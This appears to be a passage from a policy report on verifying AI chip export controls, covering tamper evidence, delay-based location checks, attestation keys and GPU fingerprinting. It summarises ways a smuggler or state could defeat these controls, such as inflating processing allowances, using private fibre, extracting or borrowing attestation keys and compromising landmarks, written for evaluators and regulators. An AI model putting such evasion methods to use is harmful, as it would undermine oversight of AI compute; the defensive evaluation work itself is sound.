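Neither a FIPS level nor an attack-potential score for the chip shows whether someone can deceive the system around it. A root of trust might keep its key secure while the operator's server reports the wrong country. A Common Criteria evaluation could cover such deception if the product under test included the landmark servers and the reporting software, but a manufacturer that submits only the chip would leave them out. Harack and colleagues warn that if governments strengthen the hardware, people trying to get around the system may turn to cyberattacks instead. Certifying the chip to a higher standard could therefore shift attacks to uncertified parts of the system.

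An evaluator who breaks one sample learns that the design can be broken, but a regulator overseeing 100,000 chips also needs to know whether the secrets from that sample would help an attacker break the others. False alarms from tamper sensors also add up across a fleet. O'Gara and colleagues caution that even rare false alerts could interfere with training on thousands of chips, and the damage would be worse if each alert permanently disabled a chip.

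Finally, a certificate describes a product at one time, while a chip may stay in service for years. According to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, the validation programme has listed certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, as historical since 21 September 2026. A certificate's status, current or historical, doesn't show whether anyone has broken the module or recently examined the modules in use.

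The standards are still useful despite these gaps. O'Gara and colleagues propose routine audits against FIPS-like standards written for AI hardware, and Petrie and colleagues suggest a modified FIPS certification for their own design. Such adaptation has a precedent in NIST's *Special Publication 800-140*, which modifies an international set of test requirements for use with FIPS 140-3. For now, it makes sense to apply the standards to the root of trust and its enclosure, and to test the network, the fleet and the effects of age separately.

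### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Researchers disagree about how strong the hardware has to be. Ansari argues that the right model is nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for signs that a state has broken its commitments. A state might alter its own chips, but doing so should leave traces that inspectors can find later. For weaker attackers, Ansari would accept a control that costs more to get around than to comply with.

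Petrie and colleagues have a higher goal, a design that withstands attacks by states, so that rival governments could all rely on it. In their design, an enclosure surrounds the chip and a separate security processor, and any attempt to open it wipes the secrets and permanently disables the chip. They accept that making an attack too expensive to repeat on each device would be an easier goal, and that the level of security they can achieve is still uncertain.

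CNAS considers tamper evidence a promising and relatively feasible next step that could be enough where occasional inspections are possible. Later chips could be harder to alter, making inspections less important. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

The right goal depends on what the control is for. If it is meant to deter smuggling, evidence of tampering has limited value, because no US inspector is likely to see a broken seal in a Chinese data centre. By then the useful evidence is that the chip is missing from Malaysia. Seals can help earlier if the smuggler has to alter the chips before moving them and an inspector arrives in between. But owners who are about to abandon their shell company won't care much about leaving evidence.

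Cost is a better deterrent here. Smugglers who comply give up the sale, so an attack has to cost more than the profit on the chip to deter them. If that profit is $10,000, a smuggler would still pay $500 per chip for an attack, but not $15,000. The control can achieve this without withstanding every state laboratory. It may need to be stronger if a state wants the chips badly enough to pay for the attack, since profit would no longer limit spending.

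Tamper evidence is much more useful under a treaty, because the parties can't disappear like a shell company and can agree in advance to let inspectors in. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and secretly alters 1,000 of them. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, and alterations always leave visible traces, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If they notice only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance is still about 78 per cent. A government that fears exposure would have to take these odds seriously.

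The same inspection works badly if the state needs only a few altered chips. With 10 altered chips out of 100,000, inspectors who examine 300 have about a 3 per cent chance of finding one. Harack and colleagues conclude that inspecting finished hardware can't feasibly protect systems in which a single modified device could let an outsider into a protected group of chips and expose large amounts of sensitive data. A treaty that relied on such a system would need hardware that resists this attack.

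Evidence can also come too late. If a forbidden training run takes three months and inspectors visit once a year, the state may have finished the model before anyone finds a broken seal. A government that has decided to leave the treaty may also stop admitting inspectors. Petrie and colleagues therefore limit tamper evidence to cases where people can inspect the chips and misuse doesn't need to be prevented immediately. They have a strong case for tamper-resistant hardware wherever a single violation would be disastrous.

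More frequent checks could narrow the gap. Harack and colleagues suggest that chips could answer cryptographic challenges every few seconds, or renew their licences often, and a late renewal would trigger an inspection. An attacker would then have very little time to take a chip apart unnoticed. But because chips often break down, inspectors would need other data, such as records of power use and network activity, to tell an attack from an ordinary failure.

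No current design clearly achieves tamper resistance or tamper evidence against a state. Harack and colleagues say that both are very hard to achieve against a state willing to spend enough time and money. They also know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. An intact seal would not reveal a weakness added at the factory, so a treaty would also need checks on manufacturing.

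Tamper evidence is a reasonable first target for a treaty with real inspection rights, as long as the violation is slow and requires many chips. Against smuggling, money and engineering time would be better spent on raising the smuggler's cost per chip and detecting missing chips quickly. In both cases, a regulator can replace the word "tamper-proof" with measurable results.

### Five things to measure

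The results in the table are invented. They are meaningful only alongside a description of the attacker, such as "an organised network that owns 5,000 chips and has six months". The first row also gives the false rejection rate, because neither error rate means much alone.

| Criterion | What the evaluator measures | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | The share of diverted or altered chips that pass | 2 in 100 pass, while 1 honest chip in 10,000 fails |
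| Time to detection | The time between the alteration or removal of a chip and an alert to someone who can act | Usually 9 days, at worst 40 |
| Cost per chip | The money and labour needed to defeat the control on one more chip, once the attacker has a working method | $4,000 and two days of a technician's time |
| Spread | How many other chips an attacker can defeat using what one broken chip reveals | None, because each chip has its own key |
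| Recoverability | How quickly, and on what share of chips already sold, the manufacturer can restore the control | 95 per cent within 30 days by firmware update; none if the flaw is in the silicon |

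## Can a chip be made to seem to be where it is not?

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that signals cannot travel faster than light. The owner of an AI chip can rewrite the software on its server or assign the chip to the wrong compute zone, but cannot make signals exceed that limit. A distant chip can still pass the check, and how often it does depends on how the verifier converts delay into distance, how close the landmarks are, and how much of the network the owner controls.

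### From milliseconds to kilometres

A landmark server measures the time between sending its challenge and receiving the signed reply. That time covers the trip to the chip, the chip's processing, and the trip back. Subtracting the processing time and halving the rest gives the longest that a one-way trip can have taken, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

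A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for a distance of up to 100 km.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 8 milliseconds, of which the chip needed 2 to produce its signature. The signal travelled for the other 6 milliseconds, 3 in each direction, so the chip is at most 600 km away. That circle includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia, but the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. The reply therefore rules out China but doesn't show which of Singapore's neighbours the chip is in. Other landmarks would produce more circles, and the chip has to be where they all overlap.

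If the owner delays the reply by 10 milliseconds, the measured time rises to 18 milliseconds and the limit to 1,600 km, but the chip is still inside the larger circle. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds for a round trip by fibre, and delaying the reply can't reduce that to 6. Added delay therefore can't falsely confirm that a chip is near a landmark, although it can make the result useless.

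This protects the verifier only if each chip must obtain a confirmation. As Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a slow reply alone doesn't show that a chip is outside a forbidden region. An official who flagged only chips shown to be in China would never catch an owner who slowed every reply. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that slowed replies could leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. A sensible rule would treat a very slow reply like a missing one.

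Allowing too much time for a reply is more dangerous than delay. If the verifier subtracts 2 milliseconds for processing but the chip signs in half a millisecond, a chip 750 km away can pass as being within 600 km. Each millisecond of unnecessary allowance adds 100 km to the distance from which a chip can pass. The verifier should therefore subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign, or nothing if nobody has measured it. In the Singapore example, subtracting nothing would raise the limit to 800 km, which still excludes China. But if the verifier accepted replies of up to 22 milliseconds to avoid failing correctly located chips on congested networks, the limit would be 2,000 km, and a chip on Hainan could pass.

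The formula also locates whatever device produced the signature, which may not be the chip if someone has extracted its key. Because of this risk, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising GPUs by their physical characteristics instead.

### Limits are safer than estimates

Some methods estimate a machine's location by treating the delay between it and each landmark as a measure of distance. Added delay can mislead the verifier by pushing the estimate away from one landmark and towards another. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2018) describes research in which an adversary could move a machine's calculated location to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen false one. The adversary added delay and also manipulated ordinary "ping" and "traceroute" messages, which do not protect their timing from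 tampering.

Requiring a signed reply to a fresh challenge fixes the weakness in the messages. If the verifier treats each delay only as an upper limit on the chip's distance, an attacker gains nothing by adding delay. The verifier can still calculate an estimated location to show on a dashboard map, but it should not decide whether a chip passes by how close that estimate is to the registered address.

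### Which signal speed to assume

The choice of speed changes the answer considerably. The table applies three speeds to the 6 milliseconds of travel time in the Singapore example.

| Assumed speed | Distance allowed per millisecond of round trip | Limit in the example | Who could beat the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical internet traffic, about 133 km per millisecond | 67 km | 400 km | An owner with an unusually direct fibre route |
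| Light in fibre, 200 km per millisecond | 100 km | 600 km | An owner with a long, fairly direct radio or laser link |
| Light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond | 150 km | 900 km | Nobody |

The figure for typical traffic, four-ninths of the speed of light, is an approximation that Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot cite in *CPV* (2015), a paper on verifying the location of internet users. It describes the average route well, but a dishonest owner doesn't have to use an average route. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that "dark fibre", cable that a company uses privately, avoids the congestion and detours that slow public traffic. A verifier who assumed ordinary internet speeds could then conclude that a chip is closer than it is.

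An implementation note that builds on the IAPS report and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes calibrating each landmark against others at known locations. The calibration would produce a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95 per cent of observed pairs below it. This adapts the limits to local networks and makes the circles smaller. But about one pair in 20 would be farther apart than the curve allows even when nobody cheats, and a dishonest owner could look for a route that is similarly fast for its distance.

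The verifier should use the speed of light in a vacuum wherever the resulting distance limit is tight enough to be useful. In Singapore, a 900 km limit is enough to rule out the chip being in China, just as a 400 km limit is. Closer to a border, the verifier may have to assume fibre speed to get a useful limit, and should then say that the result depends on the owner having no faster link.

### The best-measured method: Client Presence Verification

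The most detailed error rates come from Client Presence Verification (CPV), which Abdou and colleagues designed to check where a web user is. Three servers form a triangle around the user's claimed location. They estimate the delays among themselves and between each server and the user, and treat those delays as lengths. Lines from the user to the servers make three more triangles, whose areas add up to the area of the large triangle if the user is inside it and to more if the user is outside. Real delays never fit perfectly, so each round of measurements passes if the excess area is below a set tolerance, and the claim passes if enough rounds do.

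Internet delays often differ by direction. Among 80 pairs of servers, Abdou and colleagues found that the faster direction took less than half as long as the slower one in 13 per cent of cases. CPV estimates the delay in the faster direction for each pair, because congestion or a detour has probably affected it less.

The researchers tested CPV in April 2013 on 80 computers in the United States and Canada, on a research network called PlanetLab. They drew 34 triangles, the smallest almost the size of Maryland and the largest almost the size of Spain. For each triangle, all the other computers claimed to be at its centre, which produced 146 honest claims and 2,301 false ones. The results for fewer rounds come from Abdou and van Oorschot.

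| Honest computers included | Rounds per claim | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those well away from the triangle's edges | 600 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Only those well away from the triangle's edges | 100 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Only those well away from the triangle's edges | 10 | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| All | 600 | About 7–9% | About 12–13% |

"Well away" means at least a tenth of the nearest edge's length from that edge. Every row includes all the false claims, but leaving out honest computers near the edges still reduced false acceptances, because the researchers could set a stricter tolerance without failing the remaining honest computers.

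The choice of triangle is therefore very important, and so is the distance between the computer's real and claimed locations. CPV rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims, or 97 per cent, when that distance was more than 200 km. Combined with the overall rate in the bottom row, this suggests that between a fifth and a third of false claims from within 200 km succeeded. A system with these error rates would detect a chip's move from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai much more reliably than a move across a nearby border.

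Even the best figures are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the tolerance and pass mark for each triangle using the same computers on which they reported results, so CPV might do worse on new computers. The 2 per cent false rejection rate also comes from fewer than 146 honest claims, so it represents only one or two computers, and a few more slow connections could have doubled the rate.

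More importantly, the computers lied about their location but didn't manipulate the delays. Abdou and colleagues address manipulation with a geometric proof. They accept that delaying selected messages can make one of the estimated delays look shorter than it is. But they show that a user outside the triangle can't appear inside it by adding delay, because at least one of the measured totals would have to shrink. The proof treats delays as distances on a flat surface, which real networks only approximate. It gives good reason to expect CPV to resist added delay, but doesn't measure how well it does.

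### What tests on GPUs have found

There is much less evidence on AI chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a "rudimentary" version of delay-based verification has worked on NVIDIA H100 chips. They rate the method's effectiveness as high but give no figures for the prototype's accuracy or error rates.

A prototype shows that the chip can take part in the exchange, but not how often a dishonest owner would pass or an honest one fail. People on both sides of the debate over the Chip Security Act have read too much into the prototype's status. Trade associations say the technology is untested and needs validation at a global scale. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, replies that working H100 prototypes already exist and that demanding global validation before any deployment creates a catch-22.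 A trial on a few hundred chips could measure both error rates without a global deployment.

Alpay and Alpay published the most informative recent measurements on rented data-centre GPUs in June 2026. In an early test, they timed replies from a machine in Sofia to 30 landmarks. Each reply time gave the machine's maximum possible distance from a landmark, and so the radius of a circle around that landmark in which the machine had to be. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The overlap of the circles excluded nine false locations, such as New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik, which is about 3,700 km from Sofia.

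Results were much better with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement probes. Replies to 169 probes placed a B200, a chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, within 44 km of the data centre that its provider named. The nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km at fibre speed, or about 120 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. Replies to 167 probes placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site. The distance limit was looser for the V100, at 298 km, because the nearest reliable probe was farther away, and adding thousands of distant probes would have helped less than adding one nearby.

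These results show that ordinary network timing can achieve country-level accuracy in well-connected places, but they provide little evidence about cheating. Alpay and Alpay compared their results with the providers' stated locations, which nobody had independently confirmed. The 11 false locations they rejected for each chip were just points on a map, and no machine's owner was trying to deceive anyone. The timed replies for the B200 also came from an open network port on the host machine rather than from the GPU.

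A short exercise published in 2024 raised the opposite concern, that honest chips would often fail the check. It used the typical delay between two of Microsoft's cloud regions in South Korea, a round trip of 10 milliseconds. At fibre speed, that allows a distance of 1,000 km, although the regions are only about 325 km apart. A circle of that radius around Seoul includes all of North Korea and part of China, so a landmark in one region couldn't by itself show that a chip in the other was outside those countries. The exercise didn't test any chips or measure how often honest ones would be rejected. The delay was also a monthly median, whereas a verifier can repeat the check and keep the fastest reply. Still, the exercise shows that a real network route can be much slower than a straight cable.

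The author proposed timing an ordinary ping to the same machine and subtracting it from the signed reply's delay, so that only the unexplained part would count. This would help with congestion, but the owner could slow down the ordinary ping so that more is subtracted, and a verifier should never subtract a delay that the owner can inflate. The exercise acknowledges this danger and suggests comparing the ping with those of other machines nearby.

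Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans for a more hostile test, an 18-month project on two servers containing 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan the attacks without letting Lucid review the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if they are negative. One target is detecting an unauthorised change of location. The project separates the builder from the attacker, which earlier tests did not do, but 16 GPUs in two servers can provide only a few independent tests of location.

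### Do results from internet hosts apply to data centres?

Some differences between data centres and web users favour the verifier. Data centres are at recorded locations and have wired connections that are usually faster and steadier than a web user's. The verifier can rent a landmark server in the same city and check the same chips for months. Abdou and van Oorschot found that simulated Wi-Fi delays, which don't affect chips in server racks, raised CPV's error rates to 2 per cent for false acceptance and 4 per cent for false rejection.

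Other differences make the check harder. Data-centre firewalls often block the messages it needs. Alpay and Alpay used an open port because their B200 didn't respond to ordinary pings. According to the implementation note, cloud companies' private backbone networks can add misleading delays, and most AI chips need the server's main processor to handle the exchange for them. The owner controls that processor, so the chip itself has to produce the signature while the processor only passes it on.

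Abdou and colleagues also had a different adversary in mind, someone with a laptop who wants to watch foreign television or get into another person's account. A smuggling network might own routers, lease private cable and put technicians at both ends. The physical limit applies to both, but error rates measured on cooperative computers on the North American internet in 2013 don't predict how often smugglers would succeed. Route quality also varies by country, so a system that works in Virginia needs a separate test in Johor.

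### Unusual paths, compromised landmarks and silent chips

Network paths can cause errors in both directions. An internet provider may send traffic between two cities in the same country through a neighbouring country, which makes an honest chip look far away. The implementation note recommends using landmarks with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers, and asking those providers how they route traffic. It also recommends taking around 20 timings in a row and using the fastest. This doesn't help a cheat, because each signed reply sets a valid limit on the chip's distance, however slow the other replies are. If the result is still suspicious, the verifier would repeat the check over hours or days before flagging the chip.

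A distant chip can look close if its signal takes a faster path than expected. Testers can counter this by assuming a higher signal speed and placing landmarks near enough that the resulting distance limit still excludes the forbidden country. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near high-risk jurisdictions and a registry of where each chip should be. O'Gara and colleagues note that chips near the borders of such jurisdictions may need to be located with unusually high accuracy, and suggest combining measurements from several landmarks, over the internet or satellite networks.

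The network may have to be dense near some borders. A landmark in Seoul is only about 38 km from North Korea, so at fibre speed it would need a reply within 0.38 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in the North. If the cable route is three times as long as the straight line, as the Microsoft figures suggest, the chip would have to be within about 13 km of the landmark. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from China, so with the same kind of route a chip could be over 600 km from a landmark there and still prove that it is not in China.

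Someone who controls a landmark doesn't need a fast path, because the landmark can report a fast reply that never happened. Landmarks can also be wrong without anyone intending it. In the B200 test, one probe reported a reply in under a millisecond, though its registered location was too far away for that to be physically possible. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it contradicted the other 168.

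Several designs extend this idea to deliberate lies. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) combines signed delay measurements with an analysis method that its designers say tolerates a large fraction of dishonest participants, including landmarks. The implementation note adopts that approach and also proposes having landmarks prove which software they run and spreading them across several providers. But the worldwide share of dishonest landmarks can be misleading. If a network has 500 landmarks and only five are close enough to confirm a chip in Johor, an attacker who controls three of those five has a local majority with 0.6 per cent of the network. An evaluator should therefore count how many landmarks near each site an attacker would need to control.

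No timing method can locate a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that the check works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it would miss diversion during shipping or storage. A chip that has passed the check for months can also stop responding while it is being moved abroad.

The remedies for this are mostly administrative. A registry would record where each chip should be, and under the implementation note owners would have to report a resale or retirement. Commerce could set a date by which a newly exported chip must first check in. For chips that miss it, Avellar and Grunewald's other methods become useful, such as an inspection or a demand that the owner deliver a particular chip to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Inspectors would then use the check mainly to decide where to look.

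### Why not use satellite positioning?

Satellite positioning is much more precise than delay-based methods. IAPS gives its accuracy as about 3 to 100 metres in most cases, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. Locating a chip from nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi routers is accurate to about 50 to 500 metres in good conditions, but would typically require adding an antenna.

Both alternatives depend on information that the owner can fake. IAPS says that equipment costing about $200 can fool a GPS receiver, and considers these methods adequate only for owners who are very worried about getting caught. Satellite signals also often can't penetrate data centre walls, as AI Frontiers notes, so the owner would have to install an antenna and run a cable from it to the server.

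Europe's Galileo system now authenticates its signals, so a receiver can check that a message came from a real satellite. The implementation note suggests using this check alongside delay measurements at data centres near borders. It is a good supplement there because it could distinguish sites that are too close together for network timing to tell apart. However, an authentic message doesn't prove where the antenna is, because an owner could feed the server genuine signals received somewhere else. The delay check would still have to limit how far away the antenna could be.

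### What a test has to include

The evaluator needs to confirm where every chip is through its own staff or surveyed sites, not the provider's website. It can test false claims without sending AI chips to China. For example, it could draw a pretend border between Malaysia and Thailand, place chips on both sides, and report the ones in Bangkok as being in Kuala Lumpur. Some chips should be close to the border, because CPV did much worse on short distances than long ones.

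The attackers should control the host server and the local network, know how the check works, and be free to add delay, choose routes and lease fast links. In some trials they should also control a few landmarks. The evaluator should also test honest chips under difficult conditions, such as congestion, a broken cable and a firewall update. The evaluator can find out how many landmarks each region needs with little extra work, by collecting data from every landmark and then repeating the analysis with some left out. Those numbers are more useful than a single worldwide accuracy figure. The implementation note cites accuracy of about 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States, so results from one region can't set the number for another.

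The number of trials needed depends on the error rate the regulator wants to rule out. If the true false acceptance rate is p, the chance of seeing no false acceptances in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 trials with no false acceptances, the evaluator can say the rate is probably below 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 0.1 per cent, it would need 3,000. A single false acceptance raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need roughly 470 trials to make the 1 per cent claim.

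By this standard, even a perfect result on 16 independent chips would leave room for a false acceptance rate of almost one in five. The 16 H100s in Lucid's testbed aren't independent, since they are in only two servers and share a network. Repeating the check 1,000 times on one chip doesn't give 1,000 independent trials either, because an unusual route could affect every attempt. The evaluator should vary the sites, internet providers, landmarks and days, and count the chips that share a connection as one trial. CPV's 2,301 false claims came from just 80 computers, so they also contain less information than 2,301 independent trials would.

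Measuring the false rejection rate requires even larger samples. At CPV's best rate of 2 per cent, checking 100,000 honest chips daily would produce 2,000 false alarms a day. Reducing that to 10 a day requires a rate of one in 10,000, and demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 independent checks of honest chips without a failure. These checks are easy to collect because cooperative data centres could run them for months before any regulator acted on the results.

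The 3/n rule applies only to the kinds of attack the evaluator tried. Three hundred failed attempts to pass by adding delay would give almost no evidence about whether an owner with a private radio link could pass. The evaluator should therefore report the number of trials separately for each type of attack, and give the attackers time to invent new ones before it starts counting trials.

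## Can a chip's identity be copied or borrowed?

A prompt, correctly signed reply shows that whatever holds the chip's key is near the landmark server, but that is the chip itself only if the key can't be extracted. If a smuggler extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer every challenge while the chip worked in Shanghai. Adding landmarks would only locate that computer more precisely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their own location.

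A smuggler could also borrow an identity by having a genuine chip answer for one that has been moved. Suppose a firm registers 100 chips and secretly moves 50 of them. If the verifier only counts valid replies, the remaining 50 can each answer twice. The verifier can prevent this by listing which key belongs to which chip and requiring a reply from every key, but a copied key would still pass because it matches a listed key.

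### The life of a key

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how NVIDIA's H100 proves its identity. Each chip has a unique identity key that never changes. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret in the silicon with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. The identity key signs a certificate stating that the attestation key belongs to this GPU.

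| Stage | What happens on an H100 | What an evaluator examines |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The factory burns the identity key into the silicon | Whether anyone keeps a copy, and whether the keys are truly unpredictable |
| Storage | Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the identity key | Whether flawed firmware, debugging connections or laboratory equipment could expose it |
| Certificate | Five certificates link the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate | Whether the verifier uses its own trusted copy of the root certificate |
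| Use | The GPU signs its firmware measurements, and the verifier compares them with NVIDIA's reference values | Whether the reply is fresh and comes from the expected chip |
| Revocation | The verifier asks an NVIDIA online service whether the certificates are still valid | How fast NVIDIA can withdraw a certificate, and what the verifier does when the service doesn't answer |

An outsider can check some of these stages much more easily than others. Gu and colleagues could read the certificates, but most of the code that handles the keys is closed, and NVIDIA's public statements differ on which of two security processors produces the attestation. Gu and colleagues also scanned about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers, the settings that a host computer can normally read and change. Turning on the GPU's confidential-computing mode blanked out nearly all of them, but 1,042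 still returned values. The researchers found no key there, but they asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed positions do. Without NVIDIA's design documents, an evaluator could report only that they had found no leak.

When a test extracts a key, the evaluator should report which one. The attestation key depends on the firmware, so a firmware update should give the GPU a new attestation key, and the verifier could then refuse reports from the old firmware. A thief with the identity key, however, could sign a certificate for a new attestation key after every update. Nobody can replace the identity key without replacing the chip, so NVIDIA would have to revoke the chip's certificate.

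Revocation works only if somebody notices the theft. The clearest sign would be the same key being used to answer checks from two distant places at almost the same time, but a smuggler who has moved a chip to Shanghai has no reason to let it respond. Revocation also would not stop the chip from computing. It would only make the stand-in fail the check, which would alert an official that the chip is missing.

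An evaluator can test this stage without breaking any hardware. The manufacturer would supply a test chip and a copy of its key, and the evaluator would use the key to have an ordinary computer answer in the chip's place. The evaluator would then measure how long it took anyone to notice, and how much longer it took for every verifier to reject the key. A regulator needs these figures even if extraction is very difficult, because they show how long a single stolen key would stay useful.

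### The manufacturer's own keys

The most valuable keys are NVIDIA's signing keys, which are kept outside the chips. NVIDIA runs a certificate authority that certifies each new GPU's identity key. Anyone who could use that authority's signing key could create valid identities for GPUs that don't exist. With the firmware-signing key, an attacker could write altered firmware that a genuine GPU would run. NVIDIA also signs the reference values for good firmware, and someone who controlled that process could make the altered version pass attestation.

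An intruder or a dishonest employee could do any of this without touching a chip, and the damage could extend to a whole product line, whereas extracting a key from one GPU normally compromises only that GPU. An evaluator should therefore find out who can request a signature, whether a second person has to approve it, and whether the staff who make signatures can also edit the log. It is also useful to compare the number of identity certificates with the number of GPUs the factory made.

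The services that check attestations also have signing keys. Intel says that NVIDIA's service, for example, returns its results to Intel's Trust Authority as a signed token. Someone who could forge that token wouldn't need to forge the attestation evidence. An assessment under the June text of the Chip Security Act could easily miss all of this, because manufacturers would not have to open their signing systems to a tester.

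### What NVIDIA claims to resist

According to NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the design should resist software attacks, "basic physical attacks", cryptographic attacks, and attempts to bring back old software or replay old data. "Sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service are out of scope.

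The white paper doesn't say exactly where basic physical attacks end and sophisticated ones begin. It lists protection against basic attacks as a goal, meaning that attaching a device to connections such as those to memory should not expose data or code. Gu and colleagues give an example of a sophisticated attack, opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which they consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That is reassuring for a cloud customer, but less so for a regulator whose adversary owns thousands of chips and can afford to ruin some.

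Excluding denial of service matters just as much. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the examples of a cloud operator cutting off a customer's network access or disconnecting the GPU's power. The customer would notice and complain, but under a location control, the owner might do the same to its own chip, and nobody on site would object.

These exclusions mean that NVIDIA hasn't claimed its chips would withstand a determined owner, so a regulator who needs that assurance has to get it from a separate test. The exclusions don't show that the chips are easy to break.

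### What researchers have broken

The most relevant published attacks are on server processors (CPUs). A GPU in confidential-computing mode works with a CPU that has similar protections, and a remote customer normally checks signed statements from both, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. The main findings are:

- In 2025, two attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM broke the protections of Intel and AMD server processors, not GPUs, using physical access, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*, and Intel considers such attacks outside its threat model.
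- With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from a different computer, an attack that Intel and AMD also consider out of scope.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack, with no physical access, that extracted the root attestation secret from an earlier generation of AMD server processors but did not involve GPUs.

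The vendors' replies to TEE.fail, which became public in October 2025, suggest a fix is unlikely. Intel maintained in a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that such physical attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel believes no update can fix the memory encryption in current processors. AMD plans no firmware update, according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

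The price also shows how wrong estimates of an attack's cost can be. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier research had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than a hundredth of that. An evaluator relying on the older figure would have concluded that only well-funded attackers were a threat.

Chuang and colleagues showed that a GPU's identity can be borrowed. They ran a workload with no protection while presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU elsewhere. None of these attacks extracted a GPU's identity key, and none of the researchers tried to deceive a location control.

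Whether the same trick would defeat a location control depends on the control's design. If the verifier sends a fresh challenge to a particular GPU and checks that this GPU's own key signed the reply, a report from another GPU shouldn't pass. But an operator can currently edit the reporting agent, and a regulator might want to prevent this by running the agent in a confidential-computing environment on the CPU. The verifier would then rely on the CPU's attestation to show that nobody had altered the agent. An owner with physical access and $1,000 might be able to forge that attestation, at least on the processors in these studies.

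The vendors' promises also leave a gap. NVIDIA aims to protect against attacks that use devices attached to memory connections, but Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the protection of data in the server's main memory to the CPU makers. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from what they protect against. A regulator who read only NVIDIA's white paper could reasonably think that someone had taken responsibility for stopping them.

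Since learning of TEE.fail, some users of confidential computing have begun checking that their hardware is in a trusted cloud company's data centre, according to Chuang and colleagues. That makes sense for a customer who trusts the cloud company, but an export official can't do the same, because the official wants the attestation to help prove where the chip is. If the attestation is trustworthy only when the chip is in a known, secure place, the official needs other evidence of its location, such as an inspection.

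### Recognising a chip by its physical quirks

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip without a key, using the slight differences that manufacturing leaves even between GPUs of the same model. A physically unclonable function is a circuit or program that turns such differences into a response meant to be impossible for anyone else to reproduce. Each function still needs testing to see whether it achieves this.

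Under the proposal, the manufacturer would run a fingerprinting program on every chip before selling it. Each run starts from a different number, called a seed, and produces a different fingerprint. After the sale, a landmark server would send the chip one of those seeds, compare the result with the factory's record, and measure how long the reply took. The server would use each seed only once, so a recorded answer would be useless.

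The program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip, and the seed changes which parts of each unit are used and how long they wait.

Tee and Happel tested this in 2026 on 24 rented H200 GPUs. They ran the program 10 times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory's record and the other two as later checks. They matched each check to the most similar fingerprint on record, and repeated the analysis for the different ways of dividing the runs.

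| Method | Correct GPU identified | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run per check | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Two runs per check, keeping the better match | 100% | 98.5–100% |

In a smaller test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints. This matters because the defence against recordings would fail if someone could work out one seed's fingerprint from another's.

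These are good results for a first attempt, especially since all 24 GPUs were the same model. The program needs no new hardware, so a manufacturer could use it on chips already in production. However, the experiment's conditions were very different from those of a location control.

### From 24 chips to 100,000

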